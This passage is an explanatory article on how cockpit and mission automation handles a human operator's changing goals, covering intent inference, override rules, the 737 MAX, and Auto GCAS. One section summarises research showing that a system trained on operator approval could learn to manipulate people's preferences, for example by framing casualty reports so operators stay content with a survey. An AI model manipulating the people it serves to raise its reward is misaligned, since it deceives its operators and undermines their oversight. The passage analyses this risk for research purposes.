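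Much of the list concerns how tasks affect each other, but an operator and automation could manage every dependency between their tasks and still work towards different outcomes. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* notes that defining coordination as "managing dependencies between activities" leaves out how people resolve conflicting goals.

### Dispatchers test a two-way planner

In 2017, NASA researchers Brandt, Lachter and colleagues built a working system from similar ideas, described in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. They started from three requirements for automation that acts as a teammate. It should exchange goals and reasons with the operator, show why it recommends an action, and let the operator direct how the two divide the work.

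The researchers built these features into a simulated ground station for monitoring up to 30 airliners. When an aircraft had to divert for a reason such as bad weather or a sick passenger, the operator chose one of 13 plays, and a planning program then ranked the available airports. With the teaming features on, the operator could see how each airport scored on factors such as distance and medical care, and how much weight each factor had. A checklist showed which tasks were assigned to the operator and which to the automation.

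In one medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver. Denver was closer, but Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could raise the weight on arrival time and run the search again. The operator could therefore see in the table what the planner was optimising and use the weights to communicate their own priorities to it.

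Four airline dispatchers and two airline pilots tried the station. After about three and a half hours of training, each completed one 50-minute scenario with the teaming features and one without, in varying order. They made about six diversions in each scenario. Both scenarios included the planner, its recommendations and some of its reasoning, so the study compared a richer exchange with a more limited one.

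All six participants preferred the station with the teaming features. Their average preference for it, where 9 was the strongest, was 8.67 for situation awareness and 8.33 for reducing workload. Ratings taken directly after each scenario gave weaker support. Participants were more confident that they had chosen appropriate airports with the features than without them, averaging 7.83 out of 9 compared with 6.33, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of whether the recommendations were acceptable and how far they would rely on them did not differ significantly.

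These ratings are opinions, so they cannot show whether the operators chose better airports or chose them faster. Brandt and colleagues reported the behavioural data separately. Higher confidence is useful only if the decisions are sound, and a detailed table may lead an operator to trust a poor recommendation more. With six participants, the study could also have missed real differences. Brandt and colleagues presented it as an early demonstration to gather feedback.

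Some of that feedback concerned the station's voice announcements, which overlapped with speech from the operator and the pilot. One participant found the announcements became "somewhat mundane" during diversions. Another thought the planner needed more work before people could trust it. A stronger test of shared goals would change the operator's priority partway through a diversion, then measure how long the operator and planner took to agree on the new goal and how good the resulting decision was.

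### Is the automation a teammate?

One objection to calling automation a teammate is that an autopilot is a tool. It has no stake in the flight, cannot take responsibility for a crash, and makes no promises. Calling it a teammate could lead people to assume it understands things it doesn't, such as the meaning of a spoken "go-around".

The formal theories apply whether or not automation is aware of anything. Halpern and Moses say that a computer knows a fact if that fact is true in every possible situation that it cannot distinguish from the present one. If an autopilot's only information about the crew's goal is its modes and targets, then the autopilot at Paris was in the same state whether the crew wanted to land or to climb, and in this sense it did not know that they had changed their minds. Engineers can use this definition to find missing information without deciding whether the machine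 is a teammate.

Joint commitment fits operators and automation less well. In STEAM, an agent that sees a tank tells the others and does not evade on its own, but a pilot who sees a vehicle on the runway should not have to wait for the autopilot's confirmation before climbing. The pilot tells the autopilot only because it will otherwise continue the landing. Endsley's report describes teams, but they are far from partnerships of equals because the human members keep authority and responsibility.

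The objection is therefore right about commitment and responsibility, but operator and automation still need to exchange information. How much they should exchange depends on the automation. The Air Force guidelines recommend automating only where necessary and at the lowest level that will do, because more capable systems are harder to understand. For an autopilot, a command that works, a truthful readback and a clear refusal would meet most of the need in a go-around. A diversion planner handles weather, fuel and medical data that the operator may not have had time to read, so there is more need for it to explain its recommendation and ask what matters most.

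## Can automation work out for itself that the operator's goal has changed?

Automation can use intent inference to estimate a person's goal from their actions and the context, in the same way that a human observer might. At Paris in 2011, nobody gave the autopilot a go-around command, but the captain had pushed the thrust levers fully forward and pulled back on the control column. Pilots rarely do this when they want to land, so an observer could have guessed that the crew were abandoning the landing without hearing them talk.

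### What a push on the column reveals

A common approach is Bayesian updating. The system starts with a probability for each goal the operator might have, and revises these probabilities whenever the operator does something. For a goal *g* and an action *a*, the rule is

*P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)*

*P(g)* is the probability of the goal before the action, and *P(a | g)* is the probability that someone with that goal would take that action. The sum covers all possible goals *g′*.

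Suppose an autopilot has just received a go-around command. There is a 0.9 chance that the pilot meant it and a 0.1 chance that the pilot really wants to land and triggered it by accident, as at Nagoya. The pilot now pushes the column forward and holds it there. If 80 percent of pilots who want to land would do this, but only 2 percent of those who want to go around, the probability of landing becomes

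*(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.098 ≈ 0.82*

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 2 percent. The Moscow crew in 1991 wanted to go around and still pushed, because the climb was too steep. If 20 percent of pilots who want a go-around would push for that reason, the calculation is

*0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31*

The same push is now more likely to come from a pilot who wants to go around. To interpret it, designers need to know how often pilots push during go-arounds they want. That frequency probably varies with the aircraft's weight, since a lighter aircraft climbs more steeply.

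A second clue can help. Suppose the pilot also pulls the thrust levers back, which 60 percent of pilots who want to land would do but only 10 percent of those who want to go around. The probability that the pilot wants to land rises from 0.31 to 0.73. However, a pilot who wants to go around but finds the climb too steep has a reason both to push and to pull the levers back. If, say, 30 percent of pilots who want a go-around and are already pushing would also pull the levers back, the probability rises only to 0.47.

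Treating related clues as independent therefore makes the system overconfident. The error is worse if the system counts the same clue repeatedly. If a computer read the column once a second for five seconds and treated each reading as new evidence, its estimate would reach 0.99, even though the pilot had pushed only once.

### Telling a mistake from a change of mind

A pilot may also push the controls forward by mistake. Near Houston in 2019, the first officer did so because he wrongly thought the aircraft was stalling. If the automation had inferred that he wanted to dive and helped him, it would have made the situation worse.

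Researchers at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich, working with the aircraft maker Dornier, built a cockpit assistant called CASSY that addressed this problem. *Inferring Pilot Intent and Error as a Basis for Electronic Crew Assistance* (Wittig and Onken, 1993) treats inferring intent and inferring error together. Both inferences begin when a pilot departs from the expected actions. If the pilot has made an error, the assistant should warn the crew and keep the plan, but if the pilot has a new goal, it should change the plan.

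To tell a change of plan from an error, an assistant can compare the pilot's actions with those expected under the current plan and under the likely alternatives. For example, raising the landing gear at 800 feet is wrong during a landing but normal in a go-around. If thrust has also increased, the pilot has more likely changed plans than made a mistake. Extending the flaps at too high a speed fits neither plan, so it is probably an error.

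An action can signal a new goal and also contain an error. At Paris, the crew had changed their plan and pushed the thrust levers forward, but they didn't press the go-around switch. An assistant that had to classify this as either an error or a new intent would have missed one of the two. It needed to recognise the new goal and point out the missing step.

The Munich group tested CASSY extensively in a flight simulator. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports that by the end of the 1990s CASSY had also flown successfully on ATTAS, a German Aerospace Center (DLR) research aircraft. A related military system, CAMA, was due to fly next. *Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes CAMA as a prototype meant to interpret situations, plan and make decisions in a similar way to a person.

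According to a report from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), CASSY had been shown to be feasible, provided that reliable voice recognition and a data link to air traffic control became available. Both would give the assistant earlier evidence of a new goal. At Newcastle, the change began with a controller's spoken instruction, which everyone on the radio frequency heard. An assistant that could not receive the instruction would have had to infer the new goal from the crew's later actions.

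These flights showed that such an assistant could work on a real aircraft. Evaluating its inferences would require counting separately how often it classified errors as new goals and how often it classified new goals as errors.

Later researchers have continued with the same approach. *FRICO*, by Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam, describes an assistant for single-pilot aircraft that infers the intended plan from the sequence of the pilot's actions. It uses a hierarchy of tasks similar to the task model in Miller's playbook, but to find a goal that explains the pilot's steps rather than to fill in the steps for a given goal.

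### Why a fixed hidden goal is the wrong assumption

Robots that learn what people want often make a similar inference. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants. The person knows what that is, but the robot has only a probability for each possibility. The robot does best by learning from what the person does, and the person may do best by acting in a way that makes their goal clear.

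Li, Ni and colleagues, in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, note that many methods of this general type assume the person behaves consistently, understands the environment perfectly and is "Boltzmann rational". This last assumption means that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

*P(a | g) = exp(β Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′, g))*

Here *Q(a, g)* is how well action *a* serves goal *g*, and a larger *β* means the person more reliably chooses actions that serve the goal. The formula could provide the probabilities in the push example without a survey of pilots. But the automation would infer the wrong goal if the pilot misunderstood the situation, as the 1985 crew did when they thought the autopilot was off.

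In the basic form of the 2016 game, *θ* also stays the same throughout. That suits a robot learning how someone likes their kitchen arranged, but not automation whose operator may change goals. Suppose a pilot may be trying to land or to go around, and each action is four times as likely under the pilot's actual goal as under the other. If the autopilot starts with even odds and observes ten actions that fit a landing, the odds in favour of landing become 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one. If the pilot then decides to go around and the autopilot assumes a fixed goal, each new action divides those odds by four, so it takes ten actions to return to even odds. At one action a second, that would take ten seconds, longer than the eight available at Dubai.

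The remedy is to allow for a change between observations. Let *p* be the current probability of landing, and *h* the chance that the goal switches before the next action. The system first calculates

*p′ = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p)*

and then applies Bayes' rule to the new action. With *h* at 0.01, the probability of landing settles at about 0.997 during the approach. After the pilot changes goals, it falls to 0.95, 0.80 and 0.49 over the next three actions, so the autopilot needs three actions instead of more than ten. Raising *h* to 0.1 reduces this to two, but then two misleading actions are also enough to make the autopilot infer a change that has not happened.

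A model with a hidden state that can change in this way is called a hidden Markov model. The European project A-PiMod used one to infer pilots' most probable current intention, and trained and evaluated it on data from people flying a simulator. *Aircraft Pilot Intention Recognition for Advanced Cockpit Assistance Systems* explains that the project was motivated by the conflicting intentions that can result from poor support for partnership between crew and automation.

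Another option is to ignore old evidence. Li and colleagues use a sliding window, basing each estimate only on the person's most recent actions and starting each time with every possibility equally likely. They acknowledge that this prevents earlier beliefs from affecting the estimate but doesn't guarantee that it will settle on the right answer. They also cite a method by Ravula and colleagues (2019) for detecting when a teammate's behaviour switches.

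### An agent that adapts to its partner

Li and colleagues tested their method in a computer game in which two spaceships attack a fortress. One player, the bait, flies close to draw its fire. When the fortress lowers part of its shield to shoot, the other player, the shooter, can destroy it. The team's score is the number of times it destroys the fortress in one minute.

The researchers first built a library of 13 bait agents and 11 shooter agents with different playing styles. They ran the agents against the game in pairs and recorded which partners worked best together. The adaptive agent then follows four steps:

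1. It records the person's recent actions *a* and the situations *s* in which they took them.
2. For each agent *A* in the library with the person's role, it calculates *(1/T) Σ log π_A(aₜ | sₜ)*, where *π_A* is the probability that agent *A* would have chosen the same action and *T* is the number of moments recorded.
3. It selects the agent with the highest score as the closest match to the person.
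4. It looks up that agent's best partner and plays in the same way.

The score in the second step is closely related to Bayesian updating. If every style is equally likely at the start and each recorded action counts as separate evidence, the style with the highest score is also the most probable.

In the first experiment, 104 online participants each played with five agents that did not adapt. Teams did better when the person's style was closer to that of the agent's best partner in the library, with a correlation of 0.64 for people playing as bait and 0.83 for those playing as shooter. This suggests that the matches found between agents also worked for people.

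For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 134 people and assigned each of them one of three kinds of partner for 15 games. The adaptive partner adapted before each game to how the person had played the previous game. The fixed partner kept one randomly chosen style throughout, and the random partner received a new style for every game. After the researchers removed poor-quality data, such as unfinished games, 42 shooters and 29 baits remained. They treated the first five games as practice.

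When people played the shooter, teams with the adaptive partner scored 42.3 percent higher than those with the random partner. They also scored significantly higher than teams with the fixed partner in games six to eight, but not over the last ten games. People with a fixed partner caught up after game eight, apparently by learning to play with it. When people played the bait, the kind of partner made no significant difference to the score. The adaptive shooter rarely adapted, because it classified most human baits as the same type and so chose the same style 90 percent of the time.

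Hobbs and colleagues cite this experiment when discussing the challenge of adapting to human goals that change over time, and report that adaptive agents did better than both fixed and random ones. But the advantage over the fixed partner was temporary and appeared only for human shooters. The goal was to destroy the fortress throughout, and each person kept the same role. The agent learned how its partner liked to play, which is a different task from noticing that the partner's goal has changed. It also had a full minute of play to learn from before each adjustment.

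People can learn to work with automation that behaves consistently, even if it suits them poorly at first. Automation that keeps adapting may be harder to predict, and the operator then also has to work out what it has inferred. For their satellites, Hobbs and colleagues chose to let the operator direct the system instead of having it learn the operator's goals.

### When automation influences the goal it follows

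If a system can track a changing goal, it may also be able to change that goal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function that scores each step. In the dynamic version, the reward function *R_θ* depends on the person's state of mind *θ*, which can include preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the rest of the world.

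A designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge each step. Two simple choices are the initial reward and the real-time reward:

*Initial: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)*

*Real-time: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)*

The initial reward scores the whole mission by what the person wanted at the start. An autopilot built to maximise it would continue the landing even after the crew had decided to go around. The real-time reward scores each moment by what the person wants then, so climbing becomes the better action as soon as the crew changes its mind. This seems to be what an operator needs when priorities shift.

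Carroll and colleagues show how the real-time reward can go wrong with the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. He scores that first step at −100 but every later conspiracy theory at +100, so the total is zero after two steps and +100 after three. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under the real-time reward is to convert Bob, even though he objected at the start.

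A mission planner could have a similar incentive. Suppose designers trained the flood drone's planner over many missions to maximise its operators' approval. Operators usually approve of surveys, which go smoothly, but are often unhappy with difficult rescues. The planner might learn to increase approval by carrying out rescues better, but it might also learn to do so by presenting reports of casualties in a way that leaves the operator content to continue the survey.

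Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives, because the system has less time to benefit from changing the person. But Carroll and colleagues show that a system can benefit from influencing people even within a single step. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it gets an immediate response, although users later lose trust in the recommendations. A longer horizon would let the system take that loss of trust into account.

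The researchers compared eight objectives and found weaknesses in all of them. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In their examples, doing nothing was often the only policy that passed. The rule would also forbid a go-around if "doing nothing" means continuing the landing, because the earlier version of the pilot, who wanted to land, would object to a climb.

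The argument is based on theory and small constructed examples, so it does not show how often real systems influence people in this way. The autopilots in the accidents described earlier could not learn to do this. The risk is greater for systems that learn from operators' reactions and can plan ahead.

Influence can also be helpful. At Paris, the landing system's caution was meant to make the crew change their goal, and it did. This counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition because the crew's goal would have developed differently without the caution. Their mathematics alone cannot always distinguish a helpful warning from manipulation. They found that changing the story around an example, without changing any of its numbers, could make the same influence seem desirable.

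### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Digital assistants have recently returned to the cockpit, but trials so far have mostly not tested whether they can infer a change in the pilot's goals. In May 2025, four test pilots made four flights near Gorizia, Italy, in a four-seat light aircraft with a digital co-pilot called DARWIN. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that the scenarios included simulated emergencies and that the aims included assessing the system's robustness. In September and October, 21 commercial pilots tried another assistant, AIR-DA, in a simulator study of its effects on situation awareness and workload (DLR, 2025). To test intent inference, researchers would need to have pilots change their goals at times the assistant did not know in advance, and measure how quickly and accurately it detected each change.

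Research on artificial teammates addresses this question more directly. *JaxAHT* (2026) is a software library for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners. It includes two methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, that build a description of a teammate from past interactions. Its test partners include hand-written agents, trained agents and agents based on records of human play. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026) reported an agent that did better than several existing designs in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, when paired with new partners who were also adapting.

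A partner in such a game may change strategy while still wanting the team to succeed, which makes the problem easier than a change of goal. If the agent misreads a change of strategy, the two players get in each other's way but still work toward the same result, whereas if it misreads a change of goal, working more efficiently can make the outcome worse. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review, argues that teams with changing goals need to adjust their strategies and roles continuously, and lists real-time protocols for this as a subject for future research.

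### A false alarm, a missed change or a question

Even a good estimate leaves the automation with a choice. It can keep its present goal, switch to the one it has inferred, or ask. If *p* is the probability that the operator's goal differs from the active goal, *M* the cost of missing this, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *Q* the cost of asking, the expected costs are

- keep the present goal: *pM*
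- switch: *(1 − p)F*
- ask: *Q*

This assumes that the operator answers correctly and in time. If the automation cannot ask, it should switch when *p* is greater than *F / (F + M)*.

In the push example, the active goal is a go-around, and the automation is checking whether the pilot really wants to land. Switching to a landing by mistake could be disastrous near the ground, so let *F* be 1,000. Continuing the go-around by mistake would mean another approach and some risk from the conflict, so let *M* be 100. If answering a question takes attention the pilot can barely spare, *Q* might be 50. These values are also invented.

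| Probability that the pilot wants to land | Keep going around | Switch to landing | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 82 | 184 | 50 |
| 0.31 | 31 | 692 | 50 |

If the probability that the operator now wants to land is 0.82, the automation should ask, even though landing is much more likely to be the goal. If the probability is 0.31, it should continue the go-around without asking. It should switch to landing on its own only if the probability is above 0.95, because below that, asking does less harm than risking a false alarm.

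In Endsley's example, the automation is landing and the pilot may want to climb, and the two possible errors differ greatly in harm. An unnecessary go-around might be rated 20 for harm and an unwanted landing 1,000. With those ratings, if there is no time to ask the pilot, the automation should switch to climbing when the probability that the pilot wants to climb reaches about 2 percent. Using the same threshold for switching from climbing to landing would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

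However, acting on such weak evidence would produce many false alarms. Suppose pilots want to abandon 2 approaches in every 1,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the others. It would trigger about five unwanted go-arounds for every correct one. With the invented costs, this is still worthwhile. But crews would probably lose trust in the system or turn it off, and a go-around that surprises the crew has its own dangers. *F* has to include these effects, which could make it far greater than 20.

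Asking the operator avoids both errors only when there is time. The Paris crew barely had any, and a startled pilot may not answer at all, so designers have to decide what the automation does if there is no reply. For a drone planner choosing between a survey and a rescue, a short question such as "Divert to the casualty?" is a small interruption compared with several minutes of flying the wrong way.

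How much a question disrupts the operator also depends on their workload. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes ways to estimate workload from physiological and behavioural data together. An assistant could use such an estimate to judge when a question would be most disruptive. But workload may well be highest when goals change, so an assistant that waits for a quiet moment could ask too late.

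People also differ in how they respond to interventions. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that estimated how willing each person was to accept its help and updated that estimate during a game. In user studies, this improved team performance and people's trust in the robot. People's preferences and performance also varied with how the robot intervened. Estimating whether someone will accept help is useful for deciding whether to intervene, but it does not reveal what the person wants.

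The University of the Bundeswehr Munich, where CASSY's successors are being developed, designs its assistants to hold back while the mission is going well and intervene more strongly as the situation becomes more urgent. This reduces unnecessary questions on a long mission. In a go-around, though, the assistant may have to go from silence to its strongest response within a few seconds.

Some responses do not depend on knowing the operator's goal. The pilot in the example may be pushing because they want to land or because they want to climb less steeply, but either way they want the nose lower. The autopilot could stop trimming the nose up, which suits both goals, and then ask which one the pilot has in mind. The conflict would not get worse while it waited for the answer.

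## Who should prevail when the goals conflict?

An autopilot that can ask the pilot about a change of goal still needs a rule for when the pilot does not answer, or when following the answer would destroy the aircraft. This rule assigns authority, the power to decide which action the aircraft carries out. It can always give authority to the operator, let the automation override the operator in a few narrow emergencies, or shift authority between them according to the time available and how well each can do the job.

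### The case for the operator's final word

US rules hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight no matter how much automation is on board, even if the pilot is flying remotely. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State, discussed this in a conference talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). A pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. If automation could keep control when the pilot tried to take it back, the pilot would be responsible for actions they could not stop.

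Operators are also the best source on what they currently want. An instrument can show that a pilot is wrong about the aircraft's height, but not that the pilot is wrong about wanting to abandon a landing. At Newcastle, the pilot wanted to abandon the landing because a controller had warned about birds, and the autopilot did not have that information.

Pritchett added that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 percent of normal commercial flights, and that pilots usually deal with them quietly. Accident statistics leave out these successes, so they make pilots look like a weaker safeguard than they are. If automation had final authority, pilots might be unable to correct its faults.

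However, Pritchett does not think the present arrangement works well. People are poor monitors of rare failures, and most automation cannot detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the supervisor. The supervisor has to wait for something to go wrong and then quickly take over in a situation they rarely practise. An operator who cannot see the conflict, or cannot end it quickly, gains little from having the final word.

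### What US rules require of an override

The pilots of China Airlines 140 had the authority to disconnect their autopilots, but pushing the control column did not disconnect them. Concerns about such conflicts led the FAA to ask an advisory group to review its autopilot rule (Federal Register, 1999). The rule's current text, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, dates from 2006 and applies to airliners and other large aircraft.

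The rule gives pilots two ways to prevail. They can disengage the automation, and each pilot must have a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on the control wheel and one for the autothrottle on the thrust levers. They can also override either system by physical force. Doing so must not create a potential hazard, and the crew must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force.

The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply, defines an override as an action meant to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing without first disengaging it. It recommends that the autopilot disengage when a pilot applies "significant" force, enough to suggest that they intend to overpower it. Gently bumping the column while getting into a seat should not disengage it.

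Under the circular, however, the autothrottle may stay engaged while a pilot holds the levers, as it did at Tahiti, provided this is safe and does not lead to an uncontrolled change of thrust.

### How hard should a pilot have to push?

The FAA has accepted 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) as a significant force on some aircraft outside the approach. It has accepted higher forces for certain approaches, landings and go-arounds to reduce accidental disconnections. Airbus probably made its exceptions on the A300 for the same reason.

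However, a high threshold prolongs the conflict when the pilot is pushing deliberately. Suppose the pilot's push increases by 5 kilograms every second. A threshold of 10 kilograms would end the conflict after two seconds, and one of 30 kilograms after six. A pilot who can manage only 25 kilograms would never reach the higher threshold. At its average rate at Nagoya, the stabiliser would move about 0.8 degrees in two seconds and 2.3 degrees in six.

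The FAA's guidance makes the choice of threshold less critical by also covering forces below it. A sustained push too weak to disconnect the autopilot must not create a hazard. For example, the automatic trim should not run so far against the pilot that the aircraft moves unacceptably when the autopilot disconnects. With that protection, a threshold that is too high means the pilot needs more effort and time to disconnect the autopilot, but it does not leave the aircraft badly out of trim.

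An override by force also gives little information about what the pilot wants instead, for the same reasons that intent inference is unreliable. Disconnecting the autopilot avoids this problem because it leaves the choice of goal to the pilot, but it also lets a mistaken pilot prevail. Near Houston in 2019, the first officer pushed a sound aircraft into a dive, and disconnecting the autopilot sooner would not have stopped him.

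### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-known argument against letting automation override pilots. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. On both flights, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.

Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably when its wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle. On both flights the sensor gave a false, high reading. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but it could start again five seconds after they released them. Pulling back on the column did not stop it, although on earlier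 737s this had stopped automatic nose-down trim.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who lost control of the aircraft. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. The electric trim came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

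MCAS acted on false information. Correct data would have prevented its conflict with the crews, so the conflict arose from a factual error and not from different goals. The case still bears on who should have authority, because automation that can override a person will sometimes do so because of a faulty sensor.

The MCAS case also shows that formal authority may be of little use. Two cutout switches let pilots shut off the electric trim, and MCAS with it. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had used them on the same aircraft and landed safely. But a crew had to recognise the problem amid several misleading warnings, and act before the aerodynamic load made the manual trim too heavy to move. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts once for each high-angle event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column alone. That last limit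 lets the pilot override MCAS without first working out what is wrong.

### When the operator keeps an outdated goal

Crews, like automation, can persist with a goal they should have dropped. On an unstable approach, the aircraft is too fast, too high, off the centreline or not properly set up to land. Airlines generally tell crews to go around if this happens below a set height. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 percent of those lead to a go-around. The rest continue to a landing.

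Berman and Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation in 2006, attributed many such decisions to plan continuation bias, a tendency to carry on with the original plan after circumstances require a new one. They found it in at least 9 of 19 airline accidents they studied. In one, in March 2000, a Southwest Airlines 737 approaching Burbank, California, was more than 50 knots too fast at 1,000 feet and descending at over three times the desired rate. An automatic voice repeatedly called "sink rate" and "pull up". The first officer said nothing because he could see the captain was trying to correct the approach. The aircraft landed at 182 knots, went through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a service station. Two passengers were seriously injured.

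An earlier paper, *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998), found a similar pattern. Poor tactical decisions contributed to 25 of 37 accidents in which US investigators had found the crew's behaviour to be a cause, and crews had commonly continued with their plan when another course looked safer. The paper suggests four reasons: ambiguous cues, underestimated risk, conflicting goals such as punctuality, and failure to think through the consequences. It also raises the possibility that crews see a go-around as a loss, since people tend to take more risks to avoid a certain loss. Most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, which reinforces the habit.

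Orasanu and Martin warned that they had studied only flights with bad outcomes, and that a bad outcome makes a decision look worse than it was. Ross and Tomko (2021), in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, analysed 95 US incident reports. In more than 63 percent, the crew had continued to land, but none of nine recorded factors, including fatigue, workload and time pressure, was a statistically significant predictor of this.

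### Should the aircraft go around by itself?

A computer could judge an approach without any attachment to the plan. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) lists twelve criteria for finding unstable approaches in recorded flight data, such as flying more than 20 knots above the reference speed for three seconds. It comes from a programme coordinated by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency but is not official agency guidance. Between 1,000 and 500 feet, an approach must meet three criteria to count as unstable, but below 500 feet one is enough. During development, a stricter limit on the rate of descent produced many false alarms, which would matter much more if each one triggered a go-around.

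The possible benefit looks large. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that a decision to go around could have prevented 83 percent of the runway excursions (accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway) in a 16-year study. They also estimate that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. They appear to get this second figure by multiplying 83 percent by the 65 percent of accidents that happen during approach and landing, which would assume that going around could prevent the same share of all these accidents as of runway excursions. They note that just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach, so a system that checked only the approach would miss them.

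Going around has its own dangers. Crews surveyed for the project reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in one in ten go-arounds. If that rate held, automatic go-arounds on the 388 approaches that crews now continue would produce about 39 such outcomes.

However, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) estimates that continuing an unstable approach makes a later adverse event, usually a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. How much this matters depends on how often such events follow a stable approach. If they followed one stable approach in 10,000, they would follow roughly one continued unstable approach in 110. The two kinds of outcome also differ in severity, so these figures do not show whether always going around would be safer.

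Neither organisation proposes taking the decision away from the crew. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts, which they think could be the most effective single measure. At Burbank, however, the crew continued the approach despite repeated warnings. The UK Civil Aviation Authority expects a go-around whenever an approach fails the criteria, but lets the commander land if a specific hazard, such as a system fault or nearby traffic, makes going around more dangerous.

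### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence for letting automation override a pilot comes from fighter jets. Since 2014, US F-16s have carried an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and calculates when a recovery would have to begin. If the pilot has not acted by then, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up at about five times the force of gravity, and gives control back once the aircraft is clear.

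In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up before he was fully awake. The US Air Force, which uses the system, and Lockheed Martin, which makes it, credit it with saving more than ten pilots. Their count assumes that none of these pilots would have recovered in time, which is hard to dispute for a pilot who was unconscious.

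The developers ranked their requirements: do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then prevent collisions. The system waits so long to act because of this ranking. A pilot flying low on purpose will normally pull up before the system intervenes, so few interventions are unwanted, and the pilot can override the system.

Auto GCAS also rarely needs to infer the pilot's goal, because a pilot almost never wants to hit the ground. On an unstable approach, the crew may have a good reason to land, such as a fire, and an automatic go-around would keep them in the air for several more minutes. The case for an automatic override is therefore strong when the operator's goal is nearly certain, the harm is irreversible and the intervention is short. By that standard, an override would have been easier to justify in the dive near Houston than on the approach to Burbank.

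### An override that fails silently

Automation can also protect an operator who is busy with something else. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 people in a simulated surveillance aircraft, where they had to classify ships while an automated pilot flew. The aircraft took damage if it came within range of an enemy ship's weapons. One version of the automated pilot followed set waypoints, and the participant had to steer it around the enemy. The other version stayed out of weapons range by itself.

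The second version used a filter that changed the planned command as little as possible. If *û* is the planned command and *u* the one the aircraft carries out, the filter solves

*minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to ḣᵢ ≥ −αᵢ(hᵢ) for every enemy ship i*

Here *hᵢ* is positive outside ship *i*'s danger zone and zero at its edge, *ḣᵢ* is its rate of change, and *αᵢ* sets how quickly the aircraft may approach. The permitted speed of approach falls as *hᵢ* shrinks, and at the edge the aircraft may not move inwards.

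Neither version took much damage when there were few ships. When there were many, the filter reduced damage, although missions took longer. The filter may also have made participants less aware of the situation. In the busy condition, 70.3 percent answered a question about the situation correctly with the waypoint version, compared with 44.4 percent with the avoiding version. Some of this gap may come from differences between the questions, since one asked how many red targets had appeared and the other asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships.

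When danger zones overlapped, the filter sometimes had no solution. The automated pilot then kept flying towards the enemy without warning participants, and those who failed to step in took damage. Pritchett's demand that automation recognise its limits and ask for help applies here, because an operator who relies on a protective override needs to know when it has stopped working.

### Inagaki's rejected take-off

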